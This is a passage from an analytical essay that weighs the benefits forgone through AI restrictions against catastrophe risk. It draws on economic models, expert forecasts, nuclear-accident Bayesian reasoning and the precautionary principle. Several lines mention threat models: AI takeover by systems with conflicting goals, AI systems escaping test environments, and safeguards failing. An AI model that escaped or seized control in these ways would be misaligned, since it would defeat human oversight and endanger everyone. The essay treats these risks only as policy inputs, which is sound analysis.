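In 2008, Philipson and colleagues weighed the benefits and harms of faster drug approval more evenly. They studied a 1992 law that sped up approvals by letting the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. They estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000–310,000 life years. For an extreme upper limit on the harm, they counted all the drugs from that period that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, and estimated a loss of 56,000 life years. These estimates support faster review, but they do not show that patients would be better off if companies did not have to prove that their drugs work.

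Thalidomide had uses that nobody knew about in 1961. A few years later, a doctor in Jerusalem found that it relieved a painful complication of leprosy, and it now also treats a bone marrow cancer. The FDA approved it in 1998 under strict conditions to prevent use in pregnancy. In 1962, researchers would have estimated the benefit of keeping the drug available at close to zero.

### The disasters that did not happen

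These studies can all measure, at least roughly, what a restriction stopped people from having, but few can measure how many accidents it prevented. Makarin and colleagues say they could not quantify the safety benefit of having fewer reactors because meltdowns are too rare and too varied, so they decline to say whether the world is better or worse off. News reports and campaigners that repeat their death toll usually omit this caveat.

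By a rough calculation, Germany's nuclear phase-out probably cost more than it saved by reducing the risk of a severe accident. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at around €200 billion, so to justify a cost of €3–8 billion a year, the phase-out would have to reduce the yearly chance of such an accident in Germany by 1.5–4 percentage points. By 2011, two accidents this severe had occurred in about 14,500 years of reactor operation, counting each reactor separately. At that rate, ten German reactors would have about a 0.14% chance of one each year. The accident would have to be at least ten times as likely, or ten times as costly, before closing the reactors paid off.

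The feared loss from AI is far larger. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares a reactor meltdown with a takeover by an AI system whose goals conflict with human ones, and notes that either could exceed what any industry can pay in compensation. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost a thousand times as much as Fukushima, and a restriction costs €8 billion a year. The restriction would then be worth having if it reduced the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.004 percentage points, or one in 25,000. No accident record could confirm or rule out a reduction that small. A study that compared only deaths, prices and output would count the €8 billion every year but would show no benefit unless the catastrophe happened.

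Studies of this kind would therefore be biased against AI restrictions, and the bias grows with the size of the disaster. A restriction that worked perfectly would look like a complete waste. The historical record is biased in the same way, because it includes only disasters that people survived to study.

However, a large feared loss supports a restriction only if the restriction makes that loss less likely. The studies also leave out benefits that the restricted technologies might have brought later. Jarvis and colleagues counted the value of electricity from Germany's existing reactors, but not the value of better designs that Germany might have developed, and few people in 1962 could have guessed thalidomide's later uses. Because AI is improving so fast, most of the benefits lost to a long ban may be ones that nobody can yet name.

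Data on near misses can partly make up for the lack of data on disasters. Makarin and colleagues could not count meltdowns, but they used a database of nuclear incidents going back to 1950 to estimate how the risk of smaller accidents changed with a reactor's age and design. A regulator could similarly collect reports of AI systems escaping their test environments or of safeguards failing, and estimate whether a restriction was making such events rarer. It would still have to guess how often an escape leads to a catastrophe.

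## How can forgone benefits be weighed against the risk?

A regulator with good records of near misses might estimate how far a restriction lowers the chance of a catastrophe. To decide whether to impose it, the regulator must compare that reduction with the benefits people would give up. The arithmetic is easy, but recommendations from published models range from launching superintelligence almost immediately to spending sixty years adopting AI. The models differ mainly in which benefits and people they include.

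### The basic test

Suppose a restriction lasts T years. Write Δp for the amount by which it lowers the probability of a catastrophe, L for the loss the catastrophe would cause, b for the benefits forgone each year, and E for the costs of enforcement. The restriction passes if

Δp × L > T × b + E.

This is the earlier inequality, H₀ − H₁ > B, with the prevented harm written as a probability times a loss and with enforcement added to the costs.

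Counting in lives puts both sides in the same unit. About 8 billion people are alive. Suppose AI would save 2 million lives a year and a three-year restriction would prevent all of that. The restriction forgoes 6 million lives. Leaving enforcement aside, it must lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by at least

6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00075,

which is 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. If AI would instead end all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the restriction forgoes 180 million lives and must lower the probability by 2.25 points, or about 1 in 44.

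The table gives the required fall, in percentage points, for restrictions of different lengths and for a smaller catastrophe.

| People killed | Lives AI would save each year | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2 million | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| 8 billion | 60 million | 0.75 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 800 million | 2 million | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 800 million | 60 million | 7.5 | 22.5 | 75 |

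A restriction that forgoes benefits that would have saved 6 million lives loses more lives than it saves if the catastrophe would kill only a million people, even if the restriction is certain to prevent the catastrophe.

The benefits forgone during a pause should be weighed against how much the pause would reduce the risk, not against the whole risk. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1%, and that a three-year pause would halve it, should support the pause if AI would save 2 million lives a year but oppose it if AI would end all deaths.

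Enforcement costs little if it only means paying inspectors. Economists often value an American life at about $10 million, so spending $8 billion a year on inspections is equivalent to losing 800 lives a year. Enforcement could do far more harm if it led to a war over suspected cheating or gave governments permanent powers of surveillance.

### Delay, rivals and future generations

The test treats each year's benefits as lost for good, but that depends on what the restriction stops. If it stops only the release of new models while laboratories continue their research, people get the better models as soon as it ends, and the losses end too. Even a delay leads to deaths, though, because some patients who could have waited three years for a new drug lose only three years of relief, while others die before it arrives.

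If a restriction also stops research, the loss can be far larger than an estimate based on today's benefits, because every later advance is delayed. Suppose AI saves nobody today but would gradually improve until it prevented all 60 million yearly deaths. A three-year halt would forgo almost nothing at first, but each improvement would arrive three years late. By the time the benefits levelled off, the total loss would equal three years of benefits at their final level, or 180 million lives.

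Δp shrinks if rivals carry on. Suppose a worldwide halt would cut the risk by 0.3 percentage points, but the countries that stop account for only a fifth of the danger. Their halt cuts the risk by 0.06 points, which is below the 0.075 needed in the first example. Forgone benefits may shrink too, since people in the countries that stop might still buy drugs that foreign AI helped to discover. If the halt gives a less careful developer the lead, it could raise the risk, in which case it would fail the test whatever the benefits were worth.

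Counting future generations makes the loss from extinction far larger. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that the galaxies nearest ours could support about 10²³ people, so every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a three-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least three in a billion.

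This conclusion assumes that creating a happy person is as good as saving one, and that the delay eventually ends. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe to include anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, and a permanent ban on advanced AI might do that. Someone who accepted his argument could support a ban lasting thousands of years, which Cappelen and colleagues have in mind, but not one that nobody could ever lift.

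### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, using AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

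δ × v ≤ g,

where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at around $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. If the risk is 1% a year, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so people should use the AI. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and they should shut it down at once.

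When the risk is 1% a year, people still have to decide when to stop using the AI, because life becomes more valuable as they grow richer. The best time to stop depends on the utility function, which describes how much well-being people get from consumption. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as they do now, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

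Jones also considers functions in which extra consumption loses its value faster and total well-being has a ceiling. The parameter γ measures how quickly the value falls, and γ = 1 is the logarithmic case. At γ = 2, people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

In a second model, people face the whole risk at once when they adopt the technology. The table shows the highest probability of extinction they should accept.

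| Utility function | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies little risk. Longer life justifies much more risk, because it is the same kind of good that extinction would take away. Halving the death rate in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones seems to find γ = 2 or 3 more plausible than the logarithmic case. If that is right, a restriction that delays cures is much harder to justify than one that only delays economic growth.

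Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% to illustrate the tradeoff. The planner in his model also cannot wait while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include pauses. Houlden later found an error in his code, and the corrected version shows that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a risk of extinction that mounts over time. Even when the long-run risk looks almost negligible, a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it. Faster economic growth makes the planner willing to pay more, because extinction would then destroy a richer future.

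### Gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In its model, each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. If a disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The paper's example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they prove to harm learning.

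A sector should switch when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance that the disaster comes this year, times the chance that the sector gets stuck, times the lasting damage if it gets stuck. The safest sectors meet this condition first. Others follow as years pass without a disaster and the planner becomes more confident that none is coming.

In their numerical example, the planner starts out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster will happen, and expects it to take 20 years on average if it does. Half the sectors using AI would be stuck, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if AI raises yearly growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

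In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. The opposite holds in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output the technology adds.

The model is a better argument for decades of caution than for a short pause. Under its assumptions, three years without a disaster lower the planner's belief only from 20% to about 17.7%, while twenty years lower it to 8.4%. The model also assumes that the planner learns equally fast however few sectors use the technology. In practice, people often discover a product's faults by using it, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that this could justify early experiments in a few sectors. The model counts only economic output as a benefit, so it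 omits the deaths of people waiting for a cure.

### The timing of superintelligence

In 2003 Bostrom noted that his argument for patience weakens if only people who already exist count, a position philosophers call person-affecting. Many of those people would die of old age during a long delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out the person-affecting case. It leaves future generations for later work, so it does not retract the earlier argument.

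Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. This limit assumes that the alternative is never launching, and it depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

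A limit based on average life expectancy also leaves out people's attitudes to risk. Bostrom grants that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He also notes that x could stand for the expected share of people who die. In that case, a launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people would be acceptable under the formula, as long as the other three lived for 1,400 years.

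His timing model is more useful for judging a restriction, because it allows for a delay that makes AI safer. It starts with a risk p₀ that falls at a rate r as safety research advances, while people keep dying of other causes at a yearly rate m₀. After a successful launch, the death rate drops to m₁. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. The table applies the formula with Bostrom's values for m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). Each column shows how much of the remaining risk a year of safety research removes.

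| Initial risk of extinction | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Slow safety research favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast research also favours a fairly early one because the work is soon done.

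These delays are probably too short. The model's constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die each year. The true number is now about 60 million, or 0.75%, which matches Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. If the initial risk is 20% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, replacing 2.5% with 0.75% lengthens the best delay from about eight months to about eleven years. The true answer would be somewhat shorter than eleven years, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

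Bostrom's more elaborate models add a preference for earlier benefits, a better quality of life after launch and safety progress that varies in speed. He expects safety research to speed up once developers can test the finished system, and then to slow down. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards the capability, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. A pause would be wasted if it came too early, and could backfire if chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, because AI would then advance abruptly when the pause ended.

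In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it as a general case for speed. A reply defended the calculation as one part of a wider moral view, a part that philosophers can study separately before combining it with others. Bostrom says the analysis does not imply support for any particular policy.

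Acemoglu and Lensman weigh the output lost by waiting against the information gained, while Bostrom weighs the lives lost against safer systems. Which model better fits a restriction after a disaster depends on the capability. A limit on automated hacking would mostly forgo cheaper software and better defences, so Acemoglu and Lensman's model is closer. A limit on general scientific ability might delay cures, in which case the deaths in Bostrom's model would matter.

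### The option value of waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner holds back partly to avoid a decision that would be hard to reverse. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". It can make waiting worthwhile even when acting now would do more good than harm on average.

A model might save 20 million lives over its useful life but have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. Once its developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. Publishing today would save 20 million lives and lose an average of 10 million, for an expected net gain of 10 million. Suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would mean 2 million fewer lives saved. The developer would then publish only if the model passed. That gives a 90% chance of saving 18 million lives, or 16.2 million on average, which is 6.2 million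 more than publishing today.

The advantage of waiting depends on two assumptions: that the developer learns something from the year of testing, and that publication is irreversible. If the testing revealed nothing, the developer would publish anyway and the expected gain would fall to 8 million lives. Suppose instead that the developer runs the model on its own servers and could shut it down after 5 million deaths, before it had saved anyone. Releasing it now would then save 17.5 million lives on average, which is better than waiting. Option value is therefore a stronger reason to delay releasing open weights than to delay releasing hosted models.

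Bostrom reaches a similar result when he adds safety tests to his model. The best policy is then to launch early if the AI keeps passing the tests and to wait longer if it keeps failing. A fixed three-year restriction loses some of the benefit of testing because it lasts three years whatever the results.

A restriction can also be hard to reverse, and option value favours a pause only if someone can end it. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, for instance because the people in charge keep finding reasons to wait.

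### What AI contributes now

Current AI would probably save fewer than the assumed 2 million lives a year. Some of its best-measured medical benefits are in cancer screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of AI. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. In results published in January 2026, the AI group had 12% fewer cancers appear between screenings, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

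The trial measured cancers, and it will take years to learn whether fewer women die. Breast cancer kills about 670,000 people a year worldwide. If AI screening prevented a tenth of those deaths, which would be a remarkable success, it would save 67,000 lives a year. Saving 2 million lives a year would take about thirty advances of that size.

AI's achievements in science are easier to see, but it is harder to estimate how many lives they save. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), notes that in October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results produced by AI and referred to "future releases". It also cites accounts of mathematicians' fears for their profession. Nobody can yet say which of the results will matter outside mathematics, but leaving them out of the comparison would count their benefit as zero.

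The larger benefits are still forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts from a standing panel that includes AI experts. Its forecasts for rapid AI progress include over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can currently eradicate and a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

A ten-year gain falls between the two worked examples. If a restriction delays it by three years, the 180 million people who die in that time each miss ten years of life, a total loss of 1.8 billion life years. If people alive today have an average of 40 years left, extinction would mean losing 320 billion life years. To offset the delay, the restriction would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.56 percentage points. The 1.8 billion figure is probably too high, since many of those people would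 die before they could gain the full ten years.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the same panel estimated the probability that AI would directly cause an event in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The table gives the median expert's estimate in two scenarios. With slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

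| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points |

Suppose a three-year restriction turned the rapid scenario into the slow one, and a catastrophe killed 800 million people, the smallest number that counts as a catastrophe here. If AI would save 2 million lives a year, the restriction would need to cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points to offset the forgone benefits, which it would narrowly achieve on the 2030 figures alone. If AI would end all deaths, the restriction would need to cut the risk by 22.5 points, which it would not achieve even on the 2100 figures. The required cut would be smaller if the catastrophe killed more people. But three years might not be enough to turn one scenario into the other, and the scenarios may differ in ways that a restriction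 would not change.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher probabilities for a much broader kind of catastrophe. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the figure fell to 12%.

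A fall of 9.5 percentage points in the risk does not necessarily justify a restriction, because a catastrophe in this survey could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Cutting the probability of a million deaths by 9.5 points saves 95,000 lives on average. A restriction that forgoes saving 6 million lives would be justified only if the catastrophe would kill at least about 63 million people. The experts were also thinking of practical safety measures, and each may have imagined different ones. If such measures can remove almost half the risk while people keep using AI, a ban should be credited only with the further risk it removes.

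Some individual researchers give far higher estimates. Klainerman reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, without saying by when. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams is right, a three-year restriction would have to remove only about one-thirtieth of the risk to outweigh the forgone benefits, even if AI would otherwise end all deaths.

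These numbers are opinions, and experts have no checkable record of predicting AI catastrophes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that changing how a survey described the automation of human work moved the median forecast by more than 69 years. Averages can also hide deep disagreement. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%, while the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because a minority gave very large figures.

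None of these surveys asked directly how much a particular restriction would lower the risk, which is the figure required for the test. A government considering a three-year compute cap could ask a panel for the probability of catastrophe with and without that cap, and for the expected number of deaths. The answers would still be guesses, but they would be about the restriction's effect.

### Who bears the losses and the risk

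The test adds up lives regardless of whose they are. A restriction on medical AI most harms people who are already ill, including patients in countries that had no say in the decision. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones's model implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, since extra consumption is worth more to them. Both arguments assume that AI's benefits would reach the poor, which depends on prices and politics.

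Whether a pause improves a person's own prospects depends heavily on age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying within a year, while an 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance. Suppose a successful launch would give both of them centuries of life, and a one-year pause would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The pause would improve the 20-year-old's chances of getting those centuries and worsen the 80-year-old's. The 80-year-old might still support it for the sake of a grandchild.

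Extinction would kill people who never used AI along with those who did, and would prevent future generations from existing. The risk from smaller catastrophes is unevenly spread. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and companies that supply computing power and data among the least. They assigned most of the responsibility for prevention to developers of general-purpose models and to governments.

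A company that delays a model loses sales, while most of the added safety benefits other people, so developers have a reason to underestimate the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms which count only their own share of the damage adopt a dangerous technology too quickly, and sometimes start in the wrong sectors. They propose a tax equal to the damage each firm ignores, or a temporary ban in the sectors where a disaster would do the most harm.

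## Does a disaster justify restrictions that were not justified before it?

In May 2011, less than three months after the Fukushima accident, the German government's Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply (2011) reported that the risks of nuclear power had not changed since the accident, but that people's perception of them had. It still recommended giving up nuclear power. Parliament passed a phase-out law a month later, according to the German Federal Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*.

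If the risks were the same in June as in February, it is hard to see how the accident could have made the phase-out right. A disaster can justify a new restriction if it changes the evidence about a technology, what governments can achieve, or what they owe their citizens. It can also frighten people without changing any of these.

### How far one disaster should change a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI capability is dangerous beyond repair, meaning that no safeguard developers could add would make it safe. Call this hypothesis H. They also think that a disaster (X) within the next few years is 50% likely if H is true and 5% likely if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the belief they should hold after a disaster:

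P(H | X) = P(X | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(X | H) × P(H) + P(X | not H) × P(not H)]

= (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 53%.

The belief rises this much because the disaster was ten times as likely if the capability was beyond repair as if it was not. If the disaster was equally likely either way, the belief stays at 10%, however many people died. The table shows the belief after a disaster for different starting beliefs.

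| Belief before | Disaster 10 times as likely if beyond repair | Twice as likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% | 50% |

A rise from 10% to 53% in the probability that a capability is beyond repair can justify a restriction that was unjustified before. Suppose the restriction would save 10 million lives if the capability is beyond repair and none otherwise. The expected number of lives saved is then 1 million before the disaster and 5.3 million afterwards. If the benefits forgone are equivalent to 3 million lives, the restriction is justified only after the disaster. If they are equivalent to 500,000 lives, the government should have acted earlier, and if they are equivalent to 8 million, it still should not act.

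If the same period passes without a disaster, the belief should fall from 10% to about 5.5%. An advocate of a ban who would treat a disaster as proof of danger has to accept the absence of one as some evidence of safety.

People who already expect a disaster for ordinary reasons should learn less from one. An industry insider who sees a 10% chance that an AI capability is beyond repair might think a major AI cyberattack is 50% likely if it is and 40% likely if it is not, since criminals will attack poorly defended companies in either case. After an attack, the insider should raise the estimated chance that the capability is beyond repair only from 10% to about 12%.

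Nobody can measure these likelihoods for AI. Economists have tried to do so for nuclear power, which at least has a record of accidents. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, estimated that Fukushima made a core meltdown somewhere in the world ten times as likely in the following year. They rejected simple Bayesian updating because it treats accidents as independent, and instead used a model based on a moving average, which gives recent events more weight. This weighting helps explain why one accident had such a large effect on their estimate.

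Experts also disagreed about the risk before the accident. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, compare two estimates for a world with 400 reactors. Past accidents imply a major one about every 25 years, while engineers' safety models imply one every 2,500 years. Suppose that just after Chernobyl someone gave the engineers' estimate a 90% chance of being right and the estimate based on past accidents a 10% chance. Twenty-five years without a major accident should have made them more confident in the engineers' estimate. But an accident in any given year is a hundred times as likely under the estimate based on past accidents, so after Fukushima they should have given that one about an 80% chance.

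The German commission was therefore right that the reactors were no more dangerous than before the disaster, but a reasonable estimate of their danger could still have risen a great deal.

### Which capability is the disaster evidence about?

The country does not have tsunamis like Japan's, but Chancellor Angela Merkel reasoned that something equally unexpected might happen in Germany, according to Dialogue Earth. Her environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, said that the government could no longer rely on a calculated risk of one in ten million after an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan. Both treated Fukushima as evidence about how well engineers can foresee what could go wrong. The commission similarly argued that risk assessments rest on assumptions, such as the maximum height of a wave, and that an event can prove those assumptions wrong.

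This inference is fair, but it weakens as the conclusion broadens. The accident was strong evidence about reactors on tsunami-prone coasts and weaker evidence about reactors whose operators had planned for different hazards.

After an AI disaster, legislators would have to make the same kind of judgment. Suppose criminals steal a model's weights and use the model to black out a region. That would be good evidence about automated hacking and the developer's security, but much weaker evidence that AI can help someone make a pathogen or that AI systems will pursue goals of their own. The break-in at Hugging Face was better evidence about losing control of AI than about misuse, because no criminal directed OpenAI's models.

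The restrictions a disaster justifies also depend on its cause. Suppose investigators found that an operator had switched off a safeguard that would have stopped the attack. Such a disaster would be nearly as likely if the capability could be made safe as if it could not, so it would hardly justify banning the capability, though it would justify penalties for switching off safeguards.

The number of users matters as well. If a billion people use a capability, a serious accident may be likely even when each use is very safe. The 5% in the example would then be too low, and the belief should rise by less.

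### Fear after a disaster, and complacency before it

People rarely reason this way when they are frightened. They tend to focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is, which the American law professor Cass Sunstein named "probability neglect". *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a 1%, 99% or 100% chance of either a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock. The probability affected what they would pay to avoid the penalty far more than what they would pay to avoid the shock. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* reports a similar result for the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the researchers described the cancer vividly, people would pay the same to remove the risk even when it was ten times as large.

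Memory has a similar effect. The share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then declines as the memory fades. This suggests that support for an AI restriction will peak just when people are least able to judge the probability of another disaster.

Sunstein also discusses a "certainty effect", in which people are much keener to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%, although both changes prevent the same expected harm. This could lead the public to favour bans over milder measures, because a ban seems to remove the danger altogether. But a ban on hosted models would leave downloaded models in use, so the public might accept a stricter measure without getting the certainty it wanted.

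The usual reply is that people also neglect risks they have not yet seen. Sunstein accepts this, and his 2002 essay warns of excessive controls on small risks that come easily to mind and insufficient controls on large ones that do not. People treat risks below some threshold as zero. That is often sensible for one person, but a government has to consider the whole population, and a one-in-500,000 risk to each of 200 million people means 400 expected victims. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, written for The New Republic after Hurricane Sandy, Sunstein blames complacency on unrealistic optimism, a shortage of remembered examples and a reluctance to think about unpleasant outcomes. He suggests reminding people of cases in which things went wrong, and a disaster does this more effectively than a public information campaign.

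Hansen and Tickner conclude in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They examined 88 cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a harmless product or activity. Only four met their definition of a false alarm: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third scientists had not settled whether it was.

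In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the underlying study used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as "real". The definition of a false alarm is also too narrow here, because it requires high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist, and a government can overreact to a risk that does exist. Germany's phase-out would not count as a false alarm, because reactors can melt down, even though the phase-out probably cost more than it saved.

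The two biases can affect the same risk at different times. Voters may treat an AI catastrophe as impossible until a disaster happens and as almost certain afterwards. If the risk was large all along, fear could then lead to better policy than complacency did. But the strength of public feeling is poor evidence of how large the risk was.

### Can politics or duty justify a restriction?

A disaster that provides no new evidence of danger may still justify a restriction by making it more effective. A country that halts development removes far more of the risk if the disaster persuades its rivals to stop too. A frightened public may also obey the rules more willingly, which makes them cheaper to enforce.

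Fear can itself count as a harm. Sunstein writes that it is unpleasant and leads people to take wasteful precautions, so a government could be right to regulate to reduce it, if the relief outweighs the burdens of the regulation. After an AI disaster, this argument would support a cheap, visible measure such as an inspection programme more easily than a ban. A restriction's popularity does not by itself strengthen the case for it, because people who lose the benefits of the restricted technology lose just as much when the law is popular.

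Duties are harder to separate from evidence. The German commission disagreed about what the state owes its citizens. Supporters of one view, which the commission called categorical, held that the damage from a nuclear catastrophe has no limit in space or time, so nobody may weigh it against benefits. They added that societies make roads and buildings safer by learning from accidents, but cannot learn this way from a worst case whose consequences nobody can assess. Supporters of the other view held that every source of energy carries risk and that the state must compare them all, taking into account the probability of each kind of harm.

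An accident does not create a new duty under either view. The first view is that nobody may impose the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, which implies that Germany should never have built reactors. The second is that the state must compare risks, so an accident matters only to the extent that it changes the risk estimates.

The two groups agreed on a phase-out because both thought Germany could replace nuclear power with less risky sources. That argument would have been just as good in 2010, and it depended on what the replacements would be. The commission thought that renewable energy was clearly less risky and that fossil fuels were too, to a lesser extent, if Germany kept to its environmental targets. Later estimates of deaths from coal pollution count against the conclusion about fossil fuels.

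A disaster could give an agency a legal power to regulate that it did not have before, even if the risk is no larger. Under some American statutes, an agency may not regulate until it has shown that a risk is "significant", and a disaster could supply the proof. The Supreme Court applied this requirement to the workplace safety regulator in 1980.

### The precautionary principle

Some people think governments should not wait for a disaster. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that decision-makers should not choose a policy that is likely enough to cause very serious harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes part of the principle's appeal to cases in which governments ignored early warnings and avoidable damage followed. If the principle required a ban on dangerous AI now, the ban would not need a disaster to justify it.

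A common objection to the precautionary principle is that every option may carry a serious risk. Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* argues that the principle then "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". A ban on medical AI, for example, might prevent one catastrophe but leave millions of patients without a cure.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises a different objection in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a comment on the paper by Cappelen and colleagues. Drawing on Thoma's *Time for caution* (2022), she argues that the precautionary principle can lead to opposite conclusions about the same technology, depending on how many decisions a government considers together.

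Suppose, for illustration, that the principle forbids anything with a 1% or greater chance of causing human extinction, and that each new AI model adds 0.01 percentage points of risk. The principle permits each release on its own, so a regulator who judges models one at a time will approve two hundred of them. Together they carry a risk of about 2%, which the principle forbids. The limit is also vague in practice, so even a regulator who knows the total risk is close to it can say that one more model will make no difference.

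Vredenburgh thinks culture and habit will determine which scope politicians choose. Because they have been short-sighted about climate change, she doubts they will choose one that leads to a ban. Thoma adds that people tend to ignore risks they have already run, so even a principle that covers a long series of decisions can encourage delay.

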